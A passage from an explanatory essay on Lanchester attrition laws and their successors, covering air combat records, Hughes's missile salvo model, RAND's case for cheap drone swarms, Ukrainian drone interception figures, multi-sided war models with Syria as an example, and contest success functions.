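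Horwood and his co-authors had only daily totals for the Battle of Britain, so the true gap between the RAF and the Luftwaffe may be wider than 0.5. The Pacific figures mix single engagements with totals for several days, and they include fighting from before and after the middle of 1943, when the two sides' roles changed. The evidence against a square law for both sides is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular pair of exponents.

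Using the wrong records can reverse the result. When analysts used the RAF's claims of aircraft shot down instead of actual German losses, the RAF's exponent became 1.5 and the Luftwaffe's 0.8. British pilots overclaimed most on days of heavy fighting, and their claims rose almost with the square of their sorties. In 1940, those claims would have seemed good evidence that massed fighters were more effective.

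#### The Big Wing dispute

During the Battle of Britain, RAF commanders disagreed about how many fighters to send up together. Keith Park, who commanded the fighters of 11 Group in south-east England, usually sent up one or two squadrons at a time. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded another group, wanted to assemble "Big Wings" of five or more squadrons before attacking. In October 1940 an Air Ministry meeting endorsed the principle that the RAF would shoot down more aircraft the more it outnumbered the enemy. Park and his superior, Hugh Dowding, soon lost their posts.

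Horwood and colleagues think the meeting used the wrong measure. The RAF needed to lose few aircraft for each one it destroyed and to stop bombers from hitting its airfields, rather than to inflict the most German losses in a single fight. Big Wings took time to form up, often flew away from the enemy to do so, and sometimes arrived after the bombs had fallen. Escorting German fighters could also see them more easily. Park's small attacks began earlier and broke up the bomber formations.

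The RAF's exponent of 0.8 supports Park less directly than it seems to, because it comes from the total number of sorties each day, and a day with many sorties could be one with many small attacks. It cannot show how a Big Wing would have done compared with the same number of aircraft in separate squadrons. The practical argument about time is stronger, because aircraft that arrive late add nothing to the fight under any law. One advantage of Big Wings was that the sight of them discouraged German crews late in the battle.

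Small groups were useful in defence for a similar reason in the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina had roughly ten times as many aircraft as the British had Sea Harriers, which usually patrolled in pairs. Argentine pilots who realised a patrol had detected them often dropped their bombs and fuel tanks and went home. The patrol thus protected its ships without shooting anyone down, and an exchange ratio does not count that success.

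#### Vietnam

The most detailed records come from the air war over North Vietnam. Horwood and his co-authors used 239 encounters between January 1965 and July 1967, most with fewer than ten aircraft on each side. American F-4 fighters took part in 82 and F-105 fighter-bombers in 157. The numbers were too small to estimate exponents, so the researchers asked only whether each side's losses rose with its own numbers and with the enemy's.

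North Vietnamese losses against F-4s rose with the number of aircraft on each side, and the two numbers together explained 23 per cent of the variation. The total number of aircraft was a very strong predictor (p = 0.0004), but the difference between the two sides' numbers was not a significant one. Against F-105s, North Vietnamese losses rose slightly with the number of North Vietnamese aircraft. American losses had no significant connection with the numbers on either side.

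The paper concludes from this that the Americans should have sent F-4s in large groups, because more F-4s meant more kills. The North Vietnamese did better to fly in small groups and avoid large encounters. In his talk, MacKay gave the example of 20 North Vietnamese aircraft, which would do better in five groups of four than all together.

There is good evidence that the North Vietnamese lost more aircraft in larger encounters, but the finding about American losses is weaker. Enemy fighters shot down only 42 of the 526 American aircraft lost over North Vietnam in the bombing campaign of 1965–68, while guns and missiles on the ground accounted for the rest. With so few losses spread over so many encounters, a moderate effect of numbers could easily go undetected.

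Even so, planners kept treating numbers as decisive. John Warden, who designed the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991, argued that an outnumbered force suffers disproportionate losses, and told his pilots to think in formations of 56 aircraft. He relied on a 1970 study of monthly figures from Korea and totals from 12 campaigns of the Second World War. The Korean figures do not support him. The Second World War totals do suggest a square law, but they combine whole campaigns and compare air forces of very different quality, so they have both of the problems described at the start.

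### Where fire can be concentrated

Defenders of the square law can answer that real battles seldom meet its conditions, because most soldiers in a campaign spend most of their time waiting, moving or sheltering. On this view, the law fits the records poorly because concentrated fire is rare, but it still holds whenever such fire occurs.

Some of the evidence is consistent with this defence. The best fit comes from Iwo Jima, where two armies fought for weeks in a few square miles and the defenders mostly stayed in their positions. The small battles Weiss studied followed the law better than the large ones, and the Kursk fits improved when Dinges counted only the soldiers who were fighting.

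But the defence also implies that the square law should fit better than the other laws as fights come closer to its conditions, and often it doesn't. With only the fighting units counted at Kursk, the linear law scored more than twice as high as the square law. The mock battles in the desert had aimed fire, open ground and clear hits, yet their results were close to the logarithmic law. Lanchester thought air combat was an ideal case, but it fell short of the square law, as did termites fighting on a bare dish. Each of these cases has its own complications, but together they suggest that aimed fire in the open is not enough. The extra units also have to find targets, have room to use their weapons and actually shoot.

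Limiting the square law to fights where forces can concentrate their fire enough protects it from refutation but makes it less useful. A planner has to know beforehand whether a fight will allow that much concentration, and he cannot work this out from the equations. If he wrongly assumes the square law applies, he will overestimate how much superior numbers will help in each fight.

Numbers can still decide a campaign even when they barely affect the exchange ratio. American combat sorties in Europe rose from about 50,000 in 1943 to about 560,000 in 1944. Yet in the first six months of 1944 the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft in daylight over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own. These losses were far less lopsided than the square law would suggest, although many of the aircraft the Luftwaffe shot down were bombers, so the totals don't show that the fighters were evenly matched. The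 Luftwaffe lost because it had to fight on several fronts and ran short of pilots and fuel, while its enemies' resources kept growing.

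## Missile salvos, drones and autonomous swarms

Lanchester treated fire as a steady stream of bullets that the target can't stop, each with a small chance of hitting. A guided missile, by contrast, usually hits unless the defender shoots it down, and a few hits can put a warship out of action. Missiles also tend to arrive in a group, or salvo, so a fleet may lose most of its ships within minutes.

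Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and analyst, devised a model for such battles in the 1980s. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, assumes that each ship can shoot down a certain number of missiles per salvo, and that every good missile beyond that number hits. For two fleets of identical ships, write m for the number of well-aimed missiles that each ship fires, i for the number it can intercept, and h for the number of hits that put it out of action. If both fleets fire at once, they lose:

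B's losses = (mA − iB) ÷ h

A's losses = (mB − iA) ÷ h

A negative result counts as zero, and neither side can lose more ships than it has. In the full model, each side has its own values of m, i and h. Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares turned the model into "laws of salvo warfare", according to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1991). His first law describes an exchange of salvos as a series of separate pulses instead of continuous attrition.

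### Three ships against two

Suppose each ship fires four accurate missiles, can shoot down three, and stops fighting after two hits. When three such ships meet two, they fire 12 missiles. The two defenders stop six, and the other six are more than enough to put both out of action. The two ships fire eight missiles in return, but the three can stop nine. The larger fleet wins without taking a hit. Under the square law, it would have lost about three quarters of a ship.

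When two ships fight two others, each side fires eight missiles and stops six. Two missiles get through in each direction, so each side loses one ship.

The result changes if one side fires first. Its salvo puts one enemy ship out of action before the enemy has launched anything. The remaining enemy ship can launch only four missiles at two ships that can together stop six, and the first side's next salvo puts it out of action too. The two fleets are identical, yet one wins without loss because it found the other sooner. Hughes concluded that finding the enemy is crucial in missile combat, since a fleet wins by a wide margin only if it attacks effectively first.

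### The threshold

Interception makes the result very sensitive to numbers. The table shows the losses when both sides fire one salvo at the same time, using the same ships, with ten on side B.

| Ships on side A | A's losses | B's losses (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 9 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 14 | 0 | 10 |

With these values, A does no damage until it has more than i/m, or three quarters, of B's numbers. It destroys B's whole fleet once it has (i + h)/m, or one and a quarter times, B's numbers. Increasing A's fleet from seven ships to 13 against B's ten turns total defeat into victory with almost no losses. Under the square law, outcomes change less sharply with numbers, and 14 ships would lose about four of their own in destroying ten.

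Misjudging the enemy's defences by one missile per ship can have an equally large effect. In the fight of two against two, each side loses one ship if every ship can stop three missiles. If every ship can stop four, neither side loses a ship, and if every ship can stop only two, all four ships are out of action.

Hughes calls such a situation unstable, meaning that the stronger side can no longer count on winning. He repeats the warning in the journal version of his study, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). Instability grows as firepower increases relative to the number of hits that ships can take. If every ship in the example fires eight missiles and stops six, a simultaneous exchange between two ships on each side puts all four out of action. If one side fires first, it destroys the other in one salvo. First strikes are less decisive when ships can survive more hits or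 when there are more of them.

Hughes also found that numbers were the most consistently useful advantage. A fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships with twice the firepower, defences and toughness of the enemy's to fight on equal terms. Under the square law, twice the firepower and toughness would be enough.

The model spreads missiles evenly over the enemy fleet and assumes that interceptors stop every missile until they reach their limit. How the missiles are spread can decide the fight. If the two ships spread eight missiles evenly over the three enemy ships, none get through. If they fire all eight at one ship, and the other two are too far away to help, it stops three and the remaining five put it out of action. Ships therefore have a reason to stay close enough to protect each other.

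### Why large salvos weaken the square law

Under the square law, the larger force's advantage builds up during the fight, so a salvo that ends the battle at once leaves no time for it to grow. The table shows the results when 1,000 units and 500 units exchange simultaneous salvos without interception.

| Enemy units that each unit destroys per salvo | Survivors of the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Continuous fire (square law) | 866 |
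| 0.1 | 841 |
| 0.25 | 805 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 |

Fiske's 1905 tables used the value in the second row, which gives a result close to that of continuous fire. When each unit destroys one enemy per salvo, the result is the same as under the linear law. When each destroys two, the 500 and an army twice their size wipe each other out if both fire at once. If the 500 fire first, they destroy the larger army without loss.

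Hughes found the pattern in the fifth row in the Pacific War. In the four big carrier battles of 1942, the aircraft from one carrier could put about one enemy carrier out of action. Of the 23 carriers involved, 13 were put out of action, and by November each side had only one in working order. At that rate, three carriers that attack two first put both out of action, while two that attack three first leave only one. If both sides launch together, the larger side has one carrier left, whereas continuous fire would have left it more than two.

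By 1944 American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes had to subtract interceptions explicitly to make his model match the Battle of the Marianas. The model fits these battles partly because he chose its values after he knew their results. He cites a thesis by T. R. Beall showing that simple equations can reproduce past naval battles if the analyst knows which ships fought, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Without that knowledge, even a very detailed model cannot predict the outcome. Hughes also admitted that no fleets had yet fought the kind of missile battle he described.

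#### Missiles run out

The equations for a single salvo leave out the number of missiles each ship or aircraft carries. In a longer fight, that number limits how many targets they can destroy. Ten fighters with eight missiles each can shoot down at most 80 aircraft before they go home to reload. If 100 enemy aircraft come, at least 20 reach their targets.

Navy Matters (2014), a blog on naval affairs, describes an earlier RAND briefing on a war over Taiwan in which Chinese numbers overwhelmed the American force even though every American missile hit and every Chinese missile missed. The scenario was an illustration of numbers against quality, and its outcome depended largely on limits on how many aircraft the Americans could keep in the air. Defenders also have a limited supply of interceptors, which cost money and take time to build, so an attacker can use them up with cheap missiles or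 drones before sending better ones.

### Cheap aircraft against good ones

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) examines how AI could affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It concludes that the US military should look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

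The RAND researchers' case for mass relies on the square law. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts their example of the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. They credit the jet with a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Since the square root of nine is three, the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to match it. The researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality that anyone can expect over a capable opponent.

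They then imagine 300 superb fighters, each with the same nine-to-one advantage, against 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 survivors. ScienceBlog writes that the drones win "every time", which is true of the equations but overstates the margin. With 900 drones the fight would be even, so the drones have only about 5 per cent to spare.

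The calculation also assumes that the figure of nine is relative effectiveness, which equals the exchange ratio only when the two sides have equal numbers. If the jets had shot down nine Mustangs for each jet lost while outnumbered three to one, the square law would make each jet 27 times as effective as a Mustang, and the Americans would have needed more than five times as many aircraft.

Quantity used to be expensive because a side that bought three times as many aircraft also had to train three times as many pilots. The RAND researchers argue that AI changes this. An uncrewed aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 crewed jets,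 or about two thirds as much as the force they defeat. The saving would be smaller if the better aircraft were also uncrewed, as ScienceBlog reports they are in the example.

### If air combat does not follow the square law

Horwood and colleagues found exponents between 0.8 and 1.3 in the air battles of the Second World War, well below the 2 used in RAND's example. The table repeats the example with lower exponents, using the same one for both sides for simplicity. The last column shows how many times cheaper a drone has to be for the two forces to be evenly matched when they cost the same.

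| Exponent | Drones needed to match the 300 | Price advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 1,300 | 4.3 |
| 1.3 | 1,630 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 9.0 |

The 950 drones win only if the exponent is above about 1.9. At 1.5, all the drones are destroyed and about 156 of the 300 fighters survive. Under the linear law, 194 fighters survive. If a buyer can get 4.7 drones for the price of one good fighter, drones are the better purchase at an exponent of 1.5, but not at any exponent that Horwood and his co-authors measured.

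This is a serious objection to the example, but it matters less as drones become cheaper. Another RAND publication, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), describes expendable drones that cost orders of magnitude less than today's military systems but are good enough for their part of the job. If a drone costs a hundredth as much as a fighter that is nine times as effective, drones bought for the same money win under both the square law and the linear law. The exponent matters most for aircraft like the Valkyrie, which are only a few times cheaper than what they fight.

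A very large numerical advantage also wins under any law in which numbers help at all. Horwood and colleagues report that during the Normandy landings the Luftwaffe had 300 aircraft against 12,837 Allied ones, and that it lost those 300 and their reinforcements within ten hours.

### What autonomy changes

Evidence from human pilots may be a poor guide to fights between machines. The square law leaves out the fear that makes soldiers stop shooting or retreat, and drones don't feel fear. Their commander may still withdraw them, but he has less reason to if they are cheap. In this respect, autonomy should bring battles closer to the square law. It should also make them more lopsided, because losses are most one-sided at the end of a fight and drones are more likely to keep fighting until then.

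Shared targeting has a similar effect. Suppose 100 drones attack 100 targets, every shot hits, and each drone picks its target at random. Some targets are hit several times and others not at all, so on average the attack destroys 63. If the drones coordinate their targets, they destroy all 100. Without coordination, a larger force wastes a larger share of its shots. When 300 drones attack 100 targets at random, they destroy about 95 and waste about two thirds of their shots. A coordinated force could send 100 drones and keep the other 200 for the next fight. Software can therefore reduce some of the crowding that limited the advantage of numbers in older battles.

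Coordination needs communication, however, and an enemy can jam it. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* simulates underwater drones that search an area while some of them are lost. In one illustration, drones that cannot communicate cover only 66 per cent of the area, because the remaining drones do not take over from the missing ones. Drones that share information rearrange their search to fill the gaps. A swarm whose links fail in battle would lose this ability, and its members would go back to choosing targets independently.

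Jamming also breaks the assumption of constant effectiveness, and it can affect a whole force at once. A thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same time, so luck may not average out in a swarm as it does in a large human army. In discussing cyberspace, the RAND researchers raise the related danger that AI systems give attackers something new to break into.

#### Drones that are also ammunition

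Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit, so they can't move on to another target as the square law assumes a rifleman does. A thousand one-way drones that each succeed one time in ten destroy about 100 targets, whether they come together or in ten groups. Splitting them up is a disadvantage only if the enemy can shoot them down. If the defence can stop 300 in each wave, a single wave of 1,000 gets 700 drones through, while two waves of 500 get 400 through in total. Attackers mass drones to exceed the number the enemy can intercept, as in Hughes's model.

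For this reason, Erik Davis argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that drones work as salvos, which Hughes's model describes better than Lanchester's. (This is not the Davis who analysed the three-to-one rule.) An army has to mass its troops to take or hold a position, but massed troops are likely to be killed where cheap drones can find and hit them. He therefore expects armies to cross the dangerous zone widely dispersed, gather briefly to attack once they have suppressed the enemy's drones, and then disperse again. Lanchester's advice to concentrate would apply only while the troops were gathered.

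In an example from Erik Davis, a drone operator can send six drones at an approaching tank before it is close enough to fire at him, and the crew still has to find him. If each drone has a one in ten chance of success, six have a 47 per cent chance of stopping the tank. Davis also calculates that an army can buy more than 130 small drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. At the same success rate, those drones would destroy 13 targets on average, compared with one for the Javelin. This comparison leaves out the cost of operators, and also drones lost to jamming before they attack if the success rate doesn't already count them. But drones could cost several times as much per target and still be cheaper than the Javelin.

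### Hiding from machines that search

The RAND researchers expect better sensors and AI to favour the side that is hiding at least as often as the side that is searching, because an army can also use AI to conceal itself. They propose "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead, and show the enemy some real units to increase the confusion. They note that successful deception in the past often depended on a few talented amateurs.

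The square law gives a rough value for decoys. Suppose each real unit has k decoys that the enemy cannot tell from it, and a decoy disappears when hit. The enemy then wastes k shots on decoys for each shot at a real unit, so its effectiveness falls to 1/(1 + k) of its former value. This is equivalent to having √(1 + k) times as many real units. One decoy per unit is worth 41 per cent more units, and three per unit are worth twice as many. Three decoys are therefore cheaper than a second real unit if each costs less than a third as much as the unit.

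In RAND's example, one convincing decoy for each of the 300 fighters would reverse the result. The fighters would in effect be 18 times as effective as the drones and would win with about 200 left. The enemy would need more than 1,270 drones to match them. Deception can therefore work against mass, although both appear in the same recommendation. If each drone also has one decoy, the two effects cancel out, but the larger force has to buy more than three times as many decoys.

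In missile combat, the timing of a decoy matters. Hughes distinguishes decoys that draw missiles away before the defenders start shooting from those that draw away missiles that have got past the interceptors. In the earlier example of two ships against two, if early decoys fool a quarter of the eight incoming missiles, six remain, and the two ships can stop them all. Late decoys that fool the same share work only on the two missiles that get through, and the fleet still loses three quarters of a ship on average. Bad targeting by the attackers has as large an effect as early decoys. If three ships attack two and half their missiles go to the wrong place, the two ships can stop the remaining six.

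The RAND researchers give two reasons why AI will not make the battlefield transparent. The first is that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem. This argument is weak, because Slavík and Švígler's allocation problem is also NP-hard, and a computer can still solve it easily at realistic sizes. The second, stronger reason is that no system, however intelligent, can analyse information it doesn't have. Erik Davis also doubts that the battlefield will become transparent, because of bad weather, electronic warfare and deception, but he thinks cheap sensors will make it very hard to gather a large force unseen.

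### Simulated swarms

Two simulation studies from 2026 tested how much numbers, range and rate of fire matter when one swarm defends a valuable target against another swarm. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, every drone shoots at the nearest enemy, and its chance of hitting falls with distance. The attackers fly towards the target and steer around the defenders, while the defenders fly straight at the attackers.

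This difference in flying was enough to decide a fight between equal swarms. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers flew around the defenders, destroyed them all in the chase that followed, and then destroyed the target.

Over many combinations of weapons and numbers, the number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers and to the attackers' relative rate of fire raised to a power of about 0.6. The square law predicts a power of 0.5 and the linear law a power of 1, so the result corresponds to fighting strength that rises with numbers to the power of about 1.7. If the defenders double their rate of fire, they need 34 per cent fewer drones, compared with 29 per cent fewer under the square law and 50 per cent fewer under the linear law.

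The simulated swarms come closer to the square law than real air forces did, partly because simulated drones always know where the nearest enemy is and are never jammed. Even so, with an exponent of 1.7, RAND's 950 drones would lose, because they would need to number about 1,120.

For weapons of similar range, the effective size of the attacking swarm is

5 × e^(−1.8 × range ratio) × attackers × (rate-of-fire ratio)^0.6

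where the range ratio is the defenders' range divided by the attackers', and the rate-of-fire ratio is the attackers' rate divided by the defenders'. The study suggests buying about twice as many defenders as this number. It then poses a choice for someone who faces 50 attackers. One type of defender fires twice as fast as they do but has two thirds of their range, and the other matches them in both. By the formula, the planner needs about 99 of the first type or 83 of the second. The longer-ranged drone is therefore the better buy unless it costs over 20 per cent more. These totals are less reliable than the comparison, because the fitted curve still leaves a fifth of the attackers alive when the defenders have twice the effective number.

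When the defenders' range was very short, the effective size of the attacking swarm rose by a factor of 10 to 100. This was probably because the attackers kept their distance as they flew past, so weapons that could not reach that far were nearly useless. No reasonable number of extra drones could make up for this. In the square law, numbers can compensate for any weakness in weapons only because it assumes that every unit is in range.

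Walton and colleagues used a computer to plan the defenders' flight paths and looked for the smallest number of defenders that would protect the target against 50 attackers. That number depended strongly on range.

| Weapon range | Defenders needed, by two methods |
|---|---|
| Attackers reach 10 per cent further | 52 or 65 |
| Defenders reach 10 per cent further | 37 or 30 |

Reversing a small advantage in range cut the requirement by 29 per cent under one method and 54 per cent under the other. Under the square law, the defenders would have to become two to almost five times as effective to achieve the same reductions. The formula above gives a 29 per cent reduction for the same change. The agreement is encouraging, although the two teams share members and use similar models.

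In both cases, protection went from almost hopeless to almost certain over a narrow range of numbers, much as in the salvo model. A force slightly below the threshold may fail to protect the target, so the money spent on it can be wasted.

Walton and colleagues also found a serious error in a simpler kind of model. It kept destroyed defenders in place as obstacles, so the attackers went on steering away from them. A planning program optimizes for the model it is given, including any errors, and its plans used the destroyed defenders to divert attackers. The optimal number of defenders was 21 whichever side had the longer range, compared with between 30 and 65 in the corrected versions. Neither study has compared its results with real swarms in combat.

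### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the largest body of evidence on drone attacks, though few of the drones are autonomous. People pilot most of the small ones, and AI sometimes helps to spot targets or steer the last part of the flight. Nearly all the figures come from the Ukrainian authorities, who have the same reasons to overcount as the RAF did in 1940.

At the front, Russia used 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones between 29 October and 4 November 2026, and Ukraine reported shooting down 7,225 of them, or 91 per cent. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), which relays the figures, gives a price of about $1,500 for a basic Molniya and up to $68,000 for a Lancet. If both types get through at the same rate, Russia spends about $16,500 on Molniyas for each one that gets through, and up to $750,000 on Lancets. At that rate, the Lancet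 may not be worth buying, but the Molniya is still cheap. As Libertad Digital points out, one week's total doesn't show what Ukraine spent on stopping the drones, so it can't settle which side gained.

Russia also sends long-range Shahed drones against cities and power stations, and since the late summer of 2026 it has launched thousands with jet engines, which are harder to intercept. The table tracks these jet-powered drones. The September figures are President Zelensky's, reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). The later figures are from Ukraine's General Staff, reported by UA.NEWS in *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and, for November, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The number of jet-powered drones for October is an estimate from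 the totals and percentages.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share stopped | Jets that got through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | about 126 | 66% | about 43 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

Ukraine halved the share of jets that got through, but the number getting through fell by only about an eighth because Russia launched so many more. By 6 December the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the share stopped at 80 per cent or more. Even a defender who improves this quickly can end up letting through almost as many jets as before if the attacker's production keeps pace. In UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse says that Russia planned to build at least 3,000 jets a month by the end of the year. In late November Russia was launching about 4,800 a month,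 so it had either passed that target or was using up stocks.

These figures only partly support Hughes's version of interception. If Ukraine could stop only a fixed number of drones, the share that got through should have risen with the number launched, but it fell. On single nights, the type of drone seems to matter more than the size of the attack. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that one night in late November, Ukraine faced 162 drones, 74 of them jet-powered, and stopped 141. The following night it faced 140, 93 of them jet-powered, and stopped only 101. The number a defence can intercept evidently depends on the type of drone and rises as the defenders learn.

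Decoys make interception rates harder to interpret. Russia mixes its attack drones with unarmed or lightly armed imitations called Gerbera and Parody. The General Staff's 91 per cent interception rate for drones without jet engines in late November counts downed decoys as successes, even though a decoy that draws an interceptor has served its purpose. Drapatyi says Ukraine stops 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, and no longer considers them a problem.

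Supplies may limit Ukraine's air defence more than skill does. F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of the jets that Ukraine shoots down, which at the late-November rate is about 350 a week, and Drapatyi says the fighters are short of air-to-air missiles. Interceptor drones are cheaper, but their operators told the BBC that some Shaheds have become too fast for them. Ukraine is also severely short of interceptors for its American Patriot systems, which it needs against ballistic missiles. According to the United Nations, civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95 per cent higher than a year earlier, while Ukraine was shooting down three quarters of the long-range attack drones.

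## Three or more sides and rivalries that last

In any two-sided fight, each side gains from the other's losses, as Russia and Ukraine each do when the other loses a drone or an interceptor. With three sides, if A kills one of B's soldiers, C gains too, because that soldier can no longer shoot at either A or C. C benefits without using any fire of its own, while A has used fire that it could have aimed at C.

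Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, extend the aimed-fire equations to any number of sides, each of which chooses how to divide its fire. With three sides, let γ be the effectiveness of C's units. A aims a share a of its fire at B and the rest at C. B aims a share b at A and the rest at C, and C aims a share c at A and the rest at B. The equations are:

dA/dt = −bβB − cγC

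dB/dt = −aαA − (1 − c)γC

dC/dt = −(1 − a)αA − (1 − b)βB

In a two-sided fight, αA² − βB² stays constant, so its starting value determines the winner. Three-sided fights generally have no such constant, because the outcome depends on which opponent each side chooses to target.

### When one side can beat all the others

Kress and colleagues call a side dominant if it can win even when all its rivals fire only at it. Its best plan is then to destroy them one at a time. If each side is equally effective against all its enemies, it should start with the most effective rival, and A is dominant when

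αA0² > βB0² + γC0² + 2κB0C0

where κ is the smaller of β and γ. The last term is there because the rival whom A leaves until second keeps shooting while A deals with the first. If all three sides are equally effective, the condition becomes A0 > B0 + C0. Lanchester's army of 50,000 could fight 40,000 and then 30,000 on even terms, but to be dominant over both it would need more than 70,000.

Suppose A has 100 men, B has 80 and C has 60, and each man scores one hit every ten minutes. No side is dominant, since even A has fewer men than B and C combined. The table shows how much the outcome depends on which rival each side targets.

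| Who fires at whom | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone divides fire equally between both enemies | A wins with 55 men |
| A and B fight each other while C waits | A beats B with 60 men left, and is then level with C |
| B and C fire at A, and A fires only at B | A is destroyed, then C beats B with 46 men left |
| B and C fire at A, and A fires only at C | A is destroyed, then B beats C with 78 men left |
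| B and C fire at A, and A aims 74% of its fire at B | A is destroyed, leaving B and C with 49 men each |

In the second row, C starts with the fewest men and draws level without firing a shot. If A had started with 95 men instead of 100, C would have won the war.

The first row shows how a side that does not start out dominant can become dominant. After about four and a half minutes, A has 76 men, B has 50 and C has 25. Until then, B and C could still have stopped A by turning all their fire on it, but afterwards they cannot.

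The three sides can also divide their fire so that the force ratios stay constant. A aims 60 per cent of its fire at B and 40 per cent at C, B aims 75 per cent at A and the rest at C, and C aims two thirds at A and the rest at B. Each pair of enemies then exchanges equal fire, and all three forces halve every seven minutes. Kress and colleagues prove that such a division exists whenever no side is dominant.

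### Why nobody wins

Kress and colleagues assume that each side wants to maximise its own survivors minus everyone else's, so a side that cannot win tries to leave the winner as weak as possible. To predict how the sides will aim, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no side can do better by changing only its own plan.

A dominant side destroys the others, but if no side is dominant, the war ends in mutual annihilation. How the sides aim at first hardly matters, because when one comes close to dominance, the rest turn their fire on it and prevent it from becoming dominant. The result holds for any number of sides, and despite small mistakes, reinforcements and strokes of luck.

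If two sides agree to eliminate the third before fighting each other, the third can choose which attacker wins, or leave them evenly matched so that neither does, as the table's last three rows show. Kress and colleagues consider such a pact practically impossible with three sides left, because any slight error would let one of the partners win.

They find much the same pattern in a version of the linear law in which a side's firepower stays constant until its last man falls. Dominance is even harder to achieve in this version. Against equally effective rivals with 80 and 60 men, A needs more than 80 + 2 × 60 = 200 men, because each extra enemy side adds the same firepower however few men it has.

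The prediction of annihilation depends heavily on what the sides want. In an alternative version, each side directs its fire to slow its own losses as quickly as possible. The two most effective sides then tend to fight each other, which leaves the weakest in the best position. This agrees with older research on three-way duels, where the worst shot often has a surprisingly good chance of surviving.

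The model's prediction of annihilation is also doubtful near the end. In the example, A is down to one man after 46 minutes, and in such small forces luck decides who falls next. A version of the model with random casualties would usually leave a survivor. Real armies would probably have stopped fighting long before. The more useful prediction is that the rivals wear each other down for a long time without any of them gaining a lead.

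#### Syria

Kress and colleagues developed the model with Syria in mind. From 2011 the main parties to the war included President Assad's government with its Iranian and Hezbollah allies, the Free Syrian Army, Kurdish militias, Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra. Kress and colleagues thought none was dominant. They cautiously suggested that only a political agreement, or a strong outside power that made one side dominant, could stop the fighting before all the parties were exhausted. Russia's support for Assad made the second seem more likely.

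Russian air power helped Assad retake most of the large cities. But in late 2024 an offensive led by the successor of Jabhat al-Nusra overthrew him in less than two weeks. By then Israel had badly weakened his ally Hezbollah, and Russia was busy in Ukraine. Much of his army gave way without a serious fight. The long deadlock fits the model, although nobody measured the forces well enough to test it. The sudden end depended on willingness to fight and on what the allies were doing elsewhere, both of which the model leaves out.

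### Competing by buying arms

Rivals who expect to compete for years also have to decide how much to spend on weapons and how much on everything else. Economists study this choice with a contest success function, which turns each side's effort into its share of a prize. The most common form, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traces to Gordon Tullock, is

A's share = A^m ÷ (A^m + B^m)

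A and B are the amounts the two sides spend on arms. The share can mean a portion of the prize or the chance of winning all of it. The exponent m, called the decisiveness parameter, determines how strongly an advantage in arms affects the result.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share of a side with 100 against 80 | Share of a side with 100 against 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 59% |
| 1 | 56% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 80% |
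| 5 | 75% | 97% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a way to derive this formula from luck. Each side's arms are multiplied by a random factor, and the side with the larger product wins. The less the factor varies, the higher m is.

### When armed rivals can coexist

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks when such a rivalry can last. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include countries competing for the world's resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each participant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting for more. Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

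A simplified calculation shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose two sides always spend the same percentage of their resources on arms, and each round of fighting divides all the resources again according to the contest function. If one side has r times as much as the other, it will have r^m times as much after the next round. A lead of 1.25 to 1 changes as follows:

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
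|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 5.96 |
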